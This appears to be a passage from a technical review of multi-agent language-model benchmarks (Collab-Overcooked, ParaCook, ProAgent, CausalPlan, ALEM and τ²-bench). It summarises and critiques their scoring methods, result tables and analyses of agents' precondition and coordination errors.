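*Progress completeness* is the average of the two agents' scores at the end of a run. To judge a single request or response, the researchers measure how much it would change the score of the agent who is helping:

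ITES(*a*, *h*) = TES(*h* followed by *a*) − TES(*h*),

where *h* is what that agent has done so far and *a* is the set of requested or planned actions. A positive value means that the actions move the dish forward. If a dish requires *N* collaborations, the two measures of collaboration are

- **Initiating capability** = (1/*N*) × the number of requests with ITES > 0
- **Responding capability** = (1/*N*) × the number of responses with ITES > 0

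If Alice followed every request exactly, the initiating and responding scores would be equal. When a team's responding score is higher, the assistant must therefore sometimes correct a bad request or help without a good one.

### Results for the models of 2024

The table shows how often teams of two copies of the same model delivered the dish. Each percentage comes from 50 runs, with a time limit of 1.5 times the shortest possible time.

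| Level | Helping actions needed | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 70B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 88% | 78% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 5 | 86% | 76% | 64% | 42% | 2% |
| 3 | 7 | 68% | 56% | 14% | 22% | 0% |
| 4 | 9 | 34% | 22% | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 12 | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 17 | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Longer tasks give models more chances to fail, but this explains only part of the decline. GPT-4o's results at the first two levels fit a success rate of about 97% per helping action. At that rate it would complete about 60% of level 6 dishes, but it completed 4%. As tasks get longer, its errors must become either more frequent or harder to recover from. The time limit probably isn't the main cause of the weaker models' decline, since allowing twice the shortest time barely helped Llama 3.1 70B on the harder levels.

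Ten people, working in pairs, performed almost perfectly at every level. They saw the same information as the models in a more readable layout, so the information was evidently sufficient for the tasks. Each level had only ten human trials, but that is enough to establish a large gap between people and models at levels 5 and 6.

Most models with at least 14 billion parameters responded better than they initiated. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training in following instructions. A simpler reason may be that initiating requires more knowledge. Bob has to find his place in the recipe, notice which equipment is out of reach and turn the step into legal actions, while Alice mostly has to check a list he has already written. A low initiating score can therefore come from poor knowledge of the task rather than difficulty in dealing with a partner. In the version published in November 2025,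 which covers 13 models, Sun and colleagues again found that models understood the goal well but were weak at active collaboration.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) used the same six levels without the divided kitchen. Both agents could reach everything, both had the recipe, and neither could make requests. Every method it tested delivered the dish in almost every run. This fits the idea that the division made the original hard, although *Theory of Scene* also used a different time limit of 50 steps for every dish.

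### The missing chopping board

Sun and colleagues describe several exchanges between two copies of DeepSeek-V3, and two of them contain almost the same mistake. In one, an agent called Bob needs sliced pumpkin. He correctly reasons that the chopping board is on Alice's side and asks her to cut the pumpkin. But his formal request contains only the cutting action, and the pumpkin must be on the board before Alice can cut it. She adds the missing action to her plan, and the work continues.

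In the other, Alice is already holding an eggplant. Bob asks her to cut it and put the slices on the counter, but again omits the step of putting it on the board first. This time Alice copies the request unchanged, and the plan fails.

In both cases, Bob correctly identified what he could not do himself. His messages would have been clear to a person, who would put an eggplant on a board before cutting it without being told. He made the mistake when he translated the message into the game's actions. The mistake mattered only if Alice failed to correct it, so a team's success rate can hide one agent's precondition errors if its partner is good at correcting them.

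A third exchange failed over a more trivial mistake: Bob's request was correct, but Alice wrote "dispenser" where the game required "ingredient_dispenser", and none of her later actions could run. The mistake counts against her ability to respond, although she understood the request and planned the right steps.

### Losing the place in the recipe

To find out why collaboration got worse during a task, Sun and colleagues took moments from recorded level 3 games and asked four models to continue from them. At each moment, the correct request was one of the five actions for preparing an ingredient, from picking it up to putting the result on the counter. They used five moments for each action and ran each model 20 times from each moment.

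All the models did well on the first action and worse on later ones. The researchers classified the wrong requests as *premature* (would have been right later), *repeated* (had been right earlier) or *irrelevant*. Premature and repeated requests became more common as the task went on, especially for Llama 3.1 70B.

One possible explanation is that the models could not break "cut the pumpkin into slices" down into actions. The researchers therefore rewrote the recipe to give each of the five actions its own numbered step. Accuracy improved, but it still fell from earlier actions to later ones. They then moved the action they were testing to the start of the recipe. To test cutting, for example, they put the cutting step first and the earlier steps after it. Accuracy on the later actions rose considerably, and most of the decline disappeared.

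The gain from the rewritten recipe suggests that some errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of the actions and their preconditions. Such gaps cannot explain the remaining decline, because the rewritten recipe spelled out every action. The prompt also described what each agent was holding and what was in each piece of equipment, so the models did not have to remember the state. They still often failed to work out the next step from this information.

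The rearranged recipe is weaker evidence, because a model that ignored the kitchen and always requested the first listed step would get every answer right. The result shows that the models could produce each request, but they may not have been tracking the task any better. Sun and colleagues suggest that training makes models favour items near the start of a sequence. A stronger test would include moments when the first listed step is already complete, and would ask the model directly which steps Alice has finished.

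The scoring may also have slightly exaggerated the decline. While an agent's score is still zero, any request that contains the right first action raises the score, no matter how many useless actions it also contains. Later in the task, enough useless actions can cancel the gain from a correct one.

### ParaCook: one planner for the whole team

*ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removes the conversation between agents. A single language model plans for one to three cooks, so no partner can misunderstand a request or withhold a recipe. In the basic test, the model writes a full list of actions for each cook before anyone moves. Its prompt contains the map, the recipes, the orders, the rules and the time each action takes. The cooks can walk through one another, so they never block each other.

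The benchmark has 360 tasks, which combine six types of recipe, orders of one to four dishes, one to three cooks and five maps. GPT-5 completed 65% of them on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47%, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 45%, Claude Opus 4.1 13% and Qwen3-Max-Preview 2%. On a smaller set of tasks, human participants completed every order, while GPT-5 completed 40–50% of the hard ones, depending on the prompt.

The error logs show three common mistakes:

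- sending a cook into a cell that a workstation occupies
- using a workstation from a cell that is not next to it
- picking something up with full hands

The prompt explicitly forbids all three. In planning notation, the last two break different preconditions of the same action:

**pick-up(cook, item, station)** requires next-to(cook, station), at(item, station) and empty-hands(cook).

These mistakes may have different causes. The workstations never move, so a model that sends a cook into one has misread or ignored the map. This could happen if it gives a chopping board's own coordinates as the destination for a cook who needs to use the board. Whether a cook's hands are full depends on everything the cook has done so far, so an error about this is more likely to come from losing track of the state. Such an error also tends to cause others. If a cook holding a tomato tries to pick up a plate,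 the attempt fails, and every later action that requires the cook to have a plate may fail too.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues do not report how often each mistake occurred, so readers cannot tell from the logs which mistake matters most. Nor can they tell whether GPT-5 makes the same mistakes as weaker models but less often, or makes different ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers took away the kitchen and gave the models a list of subtasks with their durations and dependencies. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a valid schedule every time, within about 10% of the shortest possible. Claude Opus 4.1 could evidently work out which jobs had to wait for others, so its 13% in the kitchen must have had more to do with positions, hands and equipment.

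Success also fell as the number of cooks increased, even though one model controlled them all. Some of the apparent poor coordination in other tests could therefore come from the extra work of keeping track of more cooks.

### Planning with feedback from the kitchen

The same study also had the model plan a batch of actions, see what happened, and then plan the next batch. The table compares this with writing the whole plan at once. The whole-plan results in the table come from a prompt that also asked the model to reason step by step, which raised GPT-5's average from 65% to 73%.

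| Model | One plan: easy | One plan: medium | One plan: hard | With feedback: easy | With feedback: medium | With feedback: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 77% | 57% | 83% | 59% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 47% | 38% | 79% | 38% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 68% | 46% | 41% | 52% | 41% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 15% | 0% | 96% | 50% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 11% | 0% | 0% | 42% | 8% | 4% |

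Claude Opus 4.1 gained most, and it overtook GPT-5 on easy tasks. It had the same rules in both conditions, but with feedback it could also see the current state and the results of its actions. Many of its earlier failures therefore probably came from errors in predicting the state over a long plan. Some of the gain may also have come from feedback drawing attention to rules the model had overlooked.

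DeepSeek, however, did worse with feedback at every difficulty level, and Gemini did worse on medium and hard tasks. The feedback runs used only a subset of the tasks, so small differences mean little, but feedback clearly did not help every model.

### ProAgent: explaining why an action failed

Two methods are meant to correct action errors inside the agent, and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* still used both as baselines in 2026. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the older one, *ProAgent*, for the original Overcooked-AI. Its language model describes the situation, predicts what its partner will do, and chooses a skill such as filling a dish with soup. A separate program finds a path and turns the skill into movements, so the model cannot make the position errors seen in ParaCook.

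Before the skill runs, a module called the Verificator checks whether it is possible. If it isn't, the module gives the model the scene and the failed skill, and prompts it to check each precondition and find the unmet one. After a second check, the model generates an explanation of the error, which goes into the prompt for a new plan. For example, if a chef with empty hands chooses to fill a dish, the explanation should be that the chef needs to pick up a dish first, which is more useful than only reporting that the action was invalid.

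When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the Verificator, the success rate over 100 steps fell to 20%. They do not give the rate with the Verificator in place, so the size of its contribution is unknown. They also did not compare explanations with a plain error message, so it is unclear whether the explanation helps or whether a chance to retry is enough.

The reported numbers are clearer for the reasoning that comes before a plan. In the Cramped Room kitchen, the agent scored 100 points with neither an analysis of the scene nor a prediction about its partner, 184 with the analysis alone, and 204 with both. Most of the benefit in this kitchen therefore came from describing the situation before acting.

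ProAgent's scores are weak evidence of whether its language model knows the preconditions of actions, because the harness detects an impossible action and prompts the model to explain it. In the burrito-making game that Goel and colleagues used, ProAgent's prompt also lists valid actions.

A model can also write code that checks an action's preconditions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reproduces a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote for OvercookedV2. One of its functions moves the chef to a chosen cell, turns it to face the right way, and only then sends the command to interact. Once the program has the right target, it applies this check every time, while a model that writes out each action separately can miss the precondition at any step.

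### CausalPlan: learning which action comes next

*CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of ProAgent but changes how the agent chooses between possible actions. It focuses mainly on small open-weight models, which often made errors such as trying to put an onion in a pot before picking one up.

Their method starts with a trained agent playing for 200,000 time steps while a program records the state of the kitchen, the agent's last action and its next one. From these records, the method learns a table of links, each with a weight *η* between 0 and 1 for how strongly a fact or a previous action leads to a particular next action. In Cramped Room, for example, picking up an onion has a link of weight 0.6 to putting an onion in the pot and 0 to filling a dish. The link from finished soup to filling a dish has a weight of 0.9.

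During play, the language model proposes several actions with probabilities. The method adds up the links to each action *a* from everything that is currently true, and mixes the result with the model's own probability:

*p*(*a*) = *γ* × *p*_model(*a*) + (1 − *γ*) × Σⱼ *η*ⱼₐ.

It then converts these values into probabilities and draws an action. *γ* is 0.5 in most of the experiments. If the model proposes no permitted action, the method takes the permitted action with the highest total from the links.

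The table shows scores with and without the method, averaged over the five original kitchens. The partners were five agents trained by other methods.

| Model | Without CausalPlan | With CausalPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 76 | 89 |
| Llama-8B | 89 | 103 |
| Qwen-14B | 96 | 125 |
| Llama-70B | 128 | 151 |

Nguyen and colleagues report average improvements of 13–29%, depending on the model, but the totals in their results imply 15–30%. They also found fewer invalid actions in Cramped Room, the only kitchen where they report this count.

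The researchers tested the parts separately with Llama-8B in Cramped Room. The ProAgent version scored 111. Splitting the analysis and the plan into two prompts raised this to 121, adding the learned links raised it to 141, and adding the fallback action raised it to 151. Splitting the prompt added about as much as the fallback action, although the researchers say the split made little difference. With only three runs per partner, neither of these smaller gains is very certain.

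The links are learned from what a skilled agent did, so they reflect its habits as well as the preconditions of actions. For example, a pot with two onions has a link of 0.9 to adding a third. A chef can also add an onion to an empty pot, but completing a nearly full one is a good idea. Some of the improvement in scores may therefore come from copying good strategy.

Adding the weights also fails to capture that an action needs all its preconditions at once. Suppose the chef has just picked up an onion and the soup is ready. From these two facts alone, putting the onion in the pot scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and filling a dish scores 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. Filling a dish scores higher, even though the chef cannot do it while holding an onion. This may not happen often, because the full table includes more facts and the language model may not propose the impossible action, but a strict precondition check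 would rule it out completely.

CausalPlan also depends on examples from a good player. When Llama-8B collected the examples itself, the table had no link from picking up an onion to putting it in the pot, and the average score was 125 instead of 151. That is still higher than the 111 without CausalPlan, but the results varied a lot between runs.

Neither remedy achieved much in Forced Coordination. ProAgent averaged 50 points from one side of the counter and 31 from the other, compared with almost 200 in Cramped Room. CausalPlan raised Llama-70B's score from 35 to 39, a smaller change than the variation between runs. In Forced Coordination, a chef depends on its partner for some preconditions, but these agents cannot send messages, so they cannot make the requests that Collab-Overcooked tests.

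## ALEM: how much agents gain from being told the rules

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, gave one model three different amounts of information about the same game, ALEM. This comparison shows how much the model gained from being told the rules, which the kitchen tests cannot show because they put the rules in the prompt. ALEM also scores teamwork separately from everything else, so we can see which of the two improves when an agent is told more of the rules.

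### Targets that need more than one agent

ALEM builds on Craftax, a 2024 game for AI research in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and descends through nine levels. Because one player can complete Craftax alone, *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) introduced a version for three agents with different roles (forager, miner and warrior) who can trade resources. ALEM keeps the roles and trading, and adds trees, ores, building sites and monsters that require several agents at once. Each agent sees only the area around it and can send short messages to the others. A game lasts 10,000 steps unless all three agents die first.

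Some of these targets are *synchronous*, meaning that two or three agents must stand on different tiles next to the target, face it, and choose the action "Do" (or "Build", at a building site) in the same step. A lone agent always fails at some synchronous targets, while at others it can succeed but misses a bonus. Other targets need a *handover*, in which one agent starts the job and another finishes it within a few steps. The game assigns these requirements at random in each new world, so what an agent learns in one world, such as that iron needs two agents, may not hold in the next.

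In planning notation, felling a tree that needs two agents looks like this:

**fell-together(a, b, tree)** requires next-to(a, tree), next-to(b, tree), facing(a, tree) and facing(b, tree).

The notation omits the hardest requirement, that *a* and *b* must act in the same step. Neither agent can check this by observing the state beforehand, so they have to agree on when to act or guess.

A single number, α, sets the difficulty. Raising α makes the joint targets harder to complete, partly because more of them need all three agents, but doesn't change the layout of the world or the number of joint targets.

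| | Easy (α = 0.3) | Medium (α = 0.6) | Hard (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agent succeeds at another role's speciality | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Time allowed for a handover | 9–17 steps | 5–10 steps | 3–6 steps |
| Chance that a lone agent fails at a target where help is optional | 30% | 60% | 90% |

The first row shows what Tessera and colleagues call *soft specialisation*. A miner always succeeds at making a pickaxe, while a warrior succeeds with probability 1 − α and needs 1/(1 − α) attempts on average, which is 1.4 on Easy and 10 on Hard. In one Hard game, Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing the warrior, wrote in its notes that making a pickaxe might fail, "40% or whatever the config is", and that it would keep trying. It recorded the penalty but greatly underestimated it.

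### The same game with more and more instructions

Each agent earns points for its health and for the first time it completes each of 93 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. Coordination is required for 27 of these achievements. *Base reward* is the share an agent earns of the 217 points available for its health and the other achievements. *Coordination reward* is the share it earns of the 159 points available for the achievements that require coordination. Both are averaged over the three agents.

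In the experiment on instructions, three copies of Gemma-4-31B played on Hard. In the first condition, the prompt described only the available actions. The second condition added the game guide. The third also added the coordination rules and, during play, cues about specific targets.

| Information given to Gemma-4-31B | Base reward | Coordination reward |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the actions | 7.1% | 1.8% |
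| The same, plus the guide to the game | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| The same, plus coordination rules and cues | 7.3% | 8.8% |

The first row shows how far the model gets when it has to supply most of the rules itself. It may know some of them from training, since Craftax and its predecessor Crafter are public and much of the game resembles Minecraft. Action names such as "Make Wood Pickaxe" also suggest what to do. ALEM's usual list of legal actions helps too, because it leaves out recipes the agent doesn't have the materials for.

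The guide covers the recipes, which tool each material needs, and how to avoid starving. It raised base reward by three points, but the model already knew something about this kind of game, so the gain could be much larger in a game with unfamiliar rules. Tessera and colleagues could have measured this by replacing the familiar names, as Mystery Blocksworld does, but they did not.

The guide did not improve coordination. Coordination reward fell from 1.8% to 0.7%, a difference of less than two points of reward per agent that could easily be chance. It then rose to 8.8% with the last step. Gemma is unlikely to have known the coordination rules from training, because it came out by April 2026 and ALEM came out in June. Coordination reward is therefore a cleaner test than base reward of what an agent gains from being told a rule.

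However, the last step added both general task rules and cues about the current situation. One rule requires agents to approach a synchronous target from different sides. One cue states that a tree two steps north and two steps east "requires 3 agents to select Do simultaneously (fails alone)" and gives the agent's distance from it. The cues are mostly facts about the state, including which preconditions apply to which tree.

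Tessera and colleagues did not test the rules and the cues separately, so we don't know how much each contributed. The cues may well matter more, because an agent could work out most of the rules from them. The cue about the tree, for example, practically states one. Without the cues, an agent that had been told the rules would still see an ordinary tree, and would have to find out by failing that it needed three agents. Two more runs, one with only the rules and one with only the cues, would show how much each contributes.

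The last step also lowered base reward from 10.1% to 7.3%. In points, each agent lost about 6 from the base game and gained about 13 from coordination. The simplest explanation is that agents have less time to gather and build when they walk to a shared tree and wait for one another. By base reward alone, the second team was the best of the three, although it hardly coordinated.

### From one agent to a full team

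In a separate experiment, Tessera and colleagues measured how much the other agents reduced Gemma-4-31B's performance in the base game. They used the same underlying world in all four settings and counted only achievements that do not involve cooperation.

| Setting | Base reward |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 12.8% |
| Several agents, without roles or joint targets | 11.4% |
| Several agents with soft specialisation | 10.1% |
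| Full ALEM | 7.3% |

The 95% confidence intervals of neighbouring settings overlap, so the table supports an overall decline but does not show which addition caused it. Tessera and colleagues use the table only to check that the team setting adds difficulty of its own.

Even the overall decline is not purely a failure to coordinate. In full ALEM, some trees and ores yield nothing to a lone agent, so there is less that it can collect by itself. On Hard, an agent also fails nine times out of ten at another role's speciality. Base reward in a team therefore understates an agent's *task competence*, its ability to do the work when it does not have to rely on anyone. The 12.8% is a better measure of that. (It is also a different kind of solo baseline from giving one agent all of a team's work, since each ALEM agent earns its own reward.)

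Playing in a team lowered Gemma's base reward by 5.5 points, but Gemma earned only 12.8% of the available reward when it played alone. Most of its shortfall in the base game therefore had nothing to do with other agents, though some of the missing 87% may be out of reach for any player in 10,000 steps.

### Similar base rewards, very different coordination

The table shows results on Hard for teams of identical agents. All the language models had the full instructions and no training on ALEM. The agents in the last two rows had no written rules and learned the game by trial and error.

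| Team | Base reward | Coordination reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Agents trained for 100 million steps | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| Agents trained for 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |

GPT-5.4's base reward was close to Gemini's, and with ten games each the difference could be due to chance. Its coordination reward was about a quarter of Gemini's, a gap far too large to explain by chance. Tessera and colleagues conclude that doing well at the individual task does not guarantee good coordination. GPT-5.4 did cooperate in simple ways. It traded more than any other model, averaging 49 trades per game to Gemini's 29, but it revived fallen teammates half as often as Gemini did.

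GPT-5.4 had the coordination rules and the cues, so a lack of information cannot explain its low score. It may have misunderstood the rules or cues, failed to get its teammates into position, or put other goals first. The prompt gives agents some reason to put other goals first, because it asks them to maximise the *number* of achievements, while the score also depends on how many points each one is worth. If the two maximums come almost entirely from achievements, a coordination achievement is worth about six points on average and any other about three. An agent that followed the prompt literally would have no reason to prefer coordination achievements, which are usually harder to get.

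Among the joint tasks, handovers were generally easier than synchronous targets, because the second agent has a few steps to arrive. At synchronous targets where a lone agent always fails, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward and the next-best language models earned 9%. On building tasks, which need materials and tools as well as timing, Gemini earned 7% and no other model earned more than 2%.

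Most models scored about the same on every difficulty setting, averaging roughly 6% of total reward on each, probably because they completed so few joint tasks that making those tasks stricter barely affected their scores. After a billion steps, the trained agents' scores did fall as difficulty rose, from 21% of total reward on Easy to 15% on Hard.

Those agents come from four learning algorithms, and the table shows the best for each amount of training. alem-world's *Alem RL Baselines* provides all 120 trained versions, five for each combination of algorithm, difficulty and training time, so other researchers can check these reference scores. After three billion steps, the strongest algorithm reached only 18% of total reward on Hard. The trained agents had to discover the rules, whereas Gemini can read before its first step that three agents must act together. Gemini's score therefore does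 not show that it would have discovered the rules any faster.

Three of the researchers also played as a team, once on Easy and once on Hard, sharing a keyboard and talking as they went. They reached the second dungeon floor both times. On Easy all three players died after 478 steps, and on Hard the team stopped after 455 with everyone alive. Judging by the number of recorded actions, Gemini's games on Hard lasted about 1,140 steps on average and Gemma's about 410. The human sessions were less than half as long as Gemini's games, and two short sessions by people who designed the game are not enough to establish how well humans can play.

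All 13 language models date from April 2026 or earlier, and none is a Claude model, so the table doesn't show how the best models of late 2026 perform. A few scores also reflect models' trouble with the reply format. On Hard, the harness could parse an action in only 62% of the replies from Gemma-4-26B, a smaller relative of the main test model. When retries also fail, the agent does nothing for that step.

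### Messages, notes and reasoning

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the harness for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-4-31B on Hard. They could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so they reduced it.

| Change | Gemini: base | Gemini: coordination | Gemma: base | Gemma: coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| No messages | 11.6% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| No private notes | 13.6% | 13.1% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
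| Less reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 10.3% | 9.7% | 4.6% | 5.5% |

Messages mattered most for coordination and had little consistent effect on base reward, as one would expect if agents used them to agree on a place and a time. In one of Gemini's games, an agent proposed a tree that needed three agents, took the west side, sent the others to the north and south sides, and told them to wait until everyone was ready. Less reasoning lowered both kinds of reward in both models, so it seems to have made play worse overall.

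Gemma gained more from information about coordination than from the ability to talk. At the same difficulty, its coordination reward was 5.0 points lower without messages and 8.1 points lower without the rules and cues. Agents can see a cue and join a teammate already standing at the tree without talking, but they have little to say about a requirement they do not know exists.

The private notes may have helped Gemini because it used them to plan more often than Gemma did. A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled a sample of the agents' writing from all three difficulties. By its labels, 69% of Gemini's notes and 33% of Gemma's contained a plan with at least two further steps. When Gemini's reasoning contained a plan, its notes or message also contained one 89% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemma. The labelling model belongs to the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Tessera and colleagues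 did not check its labels against human ones. However, a simple count of planning words gave similar results.

Neither model recorded much of what it had learned. Words such as "tried", "failed" and "earlier" appeared in 9% of Gemini's notes and 7% of Gemma's. This may do little harm when the prompt contains the rules, but an agent that had to discover them by trial and error would need such notes, because the prompt otherwise includes only its last eight observations and actions.

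ALEM gives agents a list of legal actions, so a high base reward is weak evidence that an agent knows the recipes. The list helps much less with joint targets. It still includes "Do" when an agent stands alone at a tree that needs three agents, and the agent must work out that the attempt will fail. In this respect, ALEM tests preconditions that depend on other agents more strictly than those that don't.

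### Teams of different models

Mixed teams scored close to the average of what each member model had scored in a team with copies of itself. On Hard, a team of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-4-31B came within 0.1 points of that average, with about 10.6% of total reward, compared with 15.4% for three copies of Gemini. A team of three Gemma 4 models of different sizes was also within 0.1 points of its average.

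Tessera and colleagues infer that adding a stronger model is not enough to improve a team, and suggest that different models may have trouble matching each other's conventions and plans. But the team's score is an average of three individual rewards. If each model had earned exactly what it earns among copies of itself, the team's score would have been almost the same. The same score could also arise if Gemini earned less because its partners were unreliable, while they earned more because Gemini told them where to stand. Rewards for each member would distinguish these cases.

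## τ²-bench: company policy and a customer who also acts

The three agents in ALEM can all read the same rules, but in customer service, often only the agent knows the company's rules and only the customer can change a setting on their phone. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released *τ-bench* in 2024 to test how well agents handle customer service. One language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, who can only talk, and the agent serves that customer with software tools while following a written policy. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers also have tools.

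The policy supplies most of the task rules. For example, an airline agent may not change a basic economy flight, and must list the details of any booking change and get a clear yes before making it. The tools do not enforce all of these rules, so some are like preconditions without an action validator. According to the airline policy, for instance, the software does not check whether the rules allow a cancellation, so one that breaks them will still go through.

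In the telecom domain, the agent has 13 tools for accounts, bills and phone lines. The customer has 30 tools for inspecting and changing their phone, and is instructed to use them only when the agent asks. The agent cannot see the phone, so it has to rely on what the customer reports.

### A phone without service

Suppose a customer complains that their phone shows "No Service", and the cause is that the company suspended the line over an unpaid bill. Under the telecom policy, the fix would go like this:

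| Action | Who acts | Policy rule | Precondition | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the account | Agent | Identify the customer before giving technical support | The agent has a phone number or other identification | Customer |
| Send a payment request | Agent | Check first that the bill is overdue, because the tool does not | The bill is overdue | Neither (the agent can only check) |
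| Pay the bill | Customer | Tell the customer that a request is waiting | The request has arrived | Agent |
| Lift the suspension | Agent | Do so only if the customer has paid all overdue bills and the contract has not ended | No overdue bills, and a current contract | Customer (bills), neither (contract) |
| Restart the phone | Customer | Have the customer restart it once the line is active | The line is active | Agent |

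The agent should then ask whether the phone has a signal. If the contract has ended, the agent must not lift the suspension, even after the customer pays, and must pass the case to technical support.

An agent can know every rule in the table and still fail because it never tells the customer to restart the phone, or because the customer claims to have restarted it but has not.

### Scoring the final state, several times over

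Barres and colleagues build telecom tasks by combining small faults. They checked automatically that the listed fixes solve each task, and that no task is solved until all of its fixes are in place. In one sample task, a program switches on airplane mode and loosens the SIM card. After the conversation, the program checks only whether the phone's service status is "connected". For the airline and shop tasks, the main check compares the final database with the correct one.

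A company needs an agent that succeeds reliably, so the benchmark also reports *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts gets 75% for *k* = 1, 50% for *k* = 2 and zero for *k* = 4.

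On the original shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt (pass^1) and about 25% of the time on all eight of eight attempts (pass^8). If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and often failed others. Newer models can be more consistent. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.7% on single attempts at the airline tasks and 74.0% when all three attempts had to succeed.

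### Removing the customer, or supplying the plan

To separate reasoning from communication, Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three modes:

- **Normal:** the agent and the customer each have their own tools and have to talk.
- **No user:** the agent controls all the tools, including the phone's. It receives a ticket that describes the problem and what would count as solving it. The policy tells it to perform actions that it would otherwise ask the customer to perform.
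- **Oracle plan:** the agent has to work with the customer, but it receives the correct sequence of tool calls for both of them.

They ran this comparison on two models from April 2025. The no-user scores below come from adding the reported differences to the normal scores.

| Model | Normal | No user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | about 52% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | 42% | about 67% | 25 points |

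Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are critical bottlenecks, more so than pure reasoning, but the table does not really support that comparison. GPT-4.1 failed 66% of the time with a customer and about 48% without one, while o4-mini failed 58% of the time with a customer and about 33% without one. If the tasks an agent fails alone are also ones it would fail with a customer, most of each model's failures with a customer had to do with understanding the policy, planning or using the tools.

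The difference between the two modes also reflects more than the agent's skill at communicating. When the agent works alone, the ticket states the success criteria at the outset, and the agent reads the phone's responses directly. In the published runs of the airplane-mode task, the same phone check returned the same information in both modes, including that the SIM card was invalid. The customer passed on only that airplane mode was on and there was no signal, so the agent had to ask about the SIM card later. The simulated customer's mistakes also account for some of the difference. A human review of 50 telecom conversations found three in which the customer made a mistake that prevented success. Using a reliable script for one side of the exchange would prevent such mistakes and still keep the conversation.

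Giving the agent the correct plan helped both models, but helped o4-mini more. The agent still had to deal with the customer, so this gain must come mostly from no longer having to work out what to do. A more detailed policy with step-by-step workflows slightly improved results in the normal and no-user modes but lowered them when the agent already had the plan, perhaps because the two sets of instructions confused it.

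Both models scored close to zero in normal mode on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The advantage of controlling everything was 30–40 points on short tasks and less than 20 on long ones. A score near zero cannot fall much further when a customer is added, so the smaller advantage does not mean that communication matters less in long tasks.

### Scores since then

Telecom scores rose quickly, but not for every model. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) lists 27.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58.2% for o3 and 96.7% for GPT-5. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, reports 93.9% for GPT-5 in its own run.

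In October 2026, Yang and Shi published scores for several smaller models, each tested three times on 50 tasks per domain. GPT-5.2 simulated the customer.

| Model | Telecom | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 68.0% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.3% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.3% | 76.0% | 79.3% |

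Telecom still separates some small models from others, but it can no longer rank the best ones. Even Qwen3.5-4B, running on a laptop, scored 94.7%. With 114 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 95% has a standard error of about two points, so the test can't reliably distinguish 94% from 97%. AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford database of test results, marks the benchmark as saturated.

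A newer banking domain leaves more room for improvement. It belongs to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a March 2026 version that replaces the single policy document with 698 documents. Some tools appear only in those documents. According to Inspect Evals, the agent has to find such a tool and then unlock it or hand it to the customer before anyone can use it. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the tasks. Even when the agent received exactly the documents it needed, the best result was only 40%, so finding the right rule was not the main difficulty. Barres (2026) reports that by May the best score without this help was 37.4%. In *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 41–46%, depending on which model played the customer.

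### Faulty tasks

Some errors in early scores came from the benchmark itself. Princeton University's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy. Princeton also withdrew one agent's results from its leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, in December 2025 because the examples in the agent's prompt included test tasks.

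Barres and colleagues revised the airline and shop tasks for τ²-bench, and Sierra made further corrections in March 2026. Many of these corrections came from τ²-Bench Verified, an audit by Amazon, and several came from Anthropic. *MAD-OPD* (2026) counts more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks. The same model can therefore score differently on different versions of the benchmark.

### Customers who are too helpful

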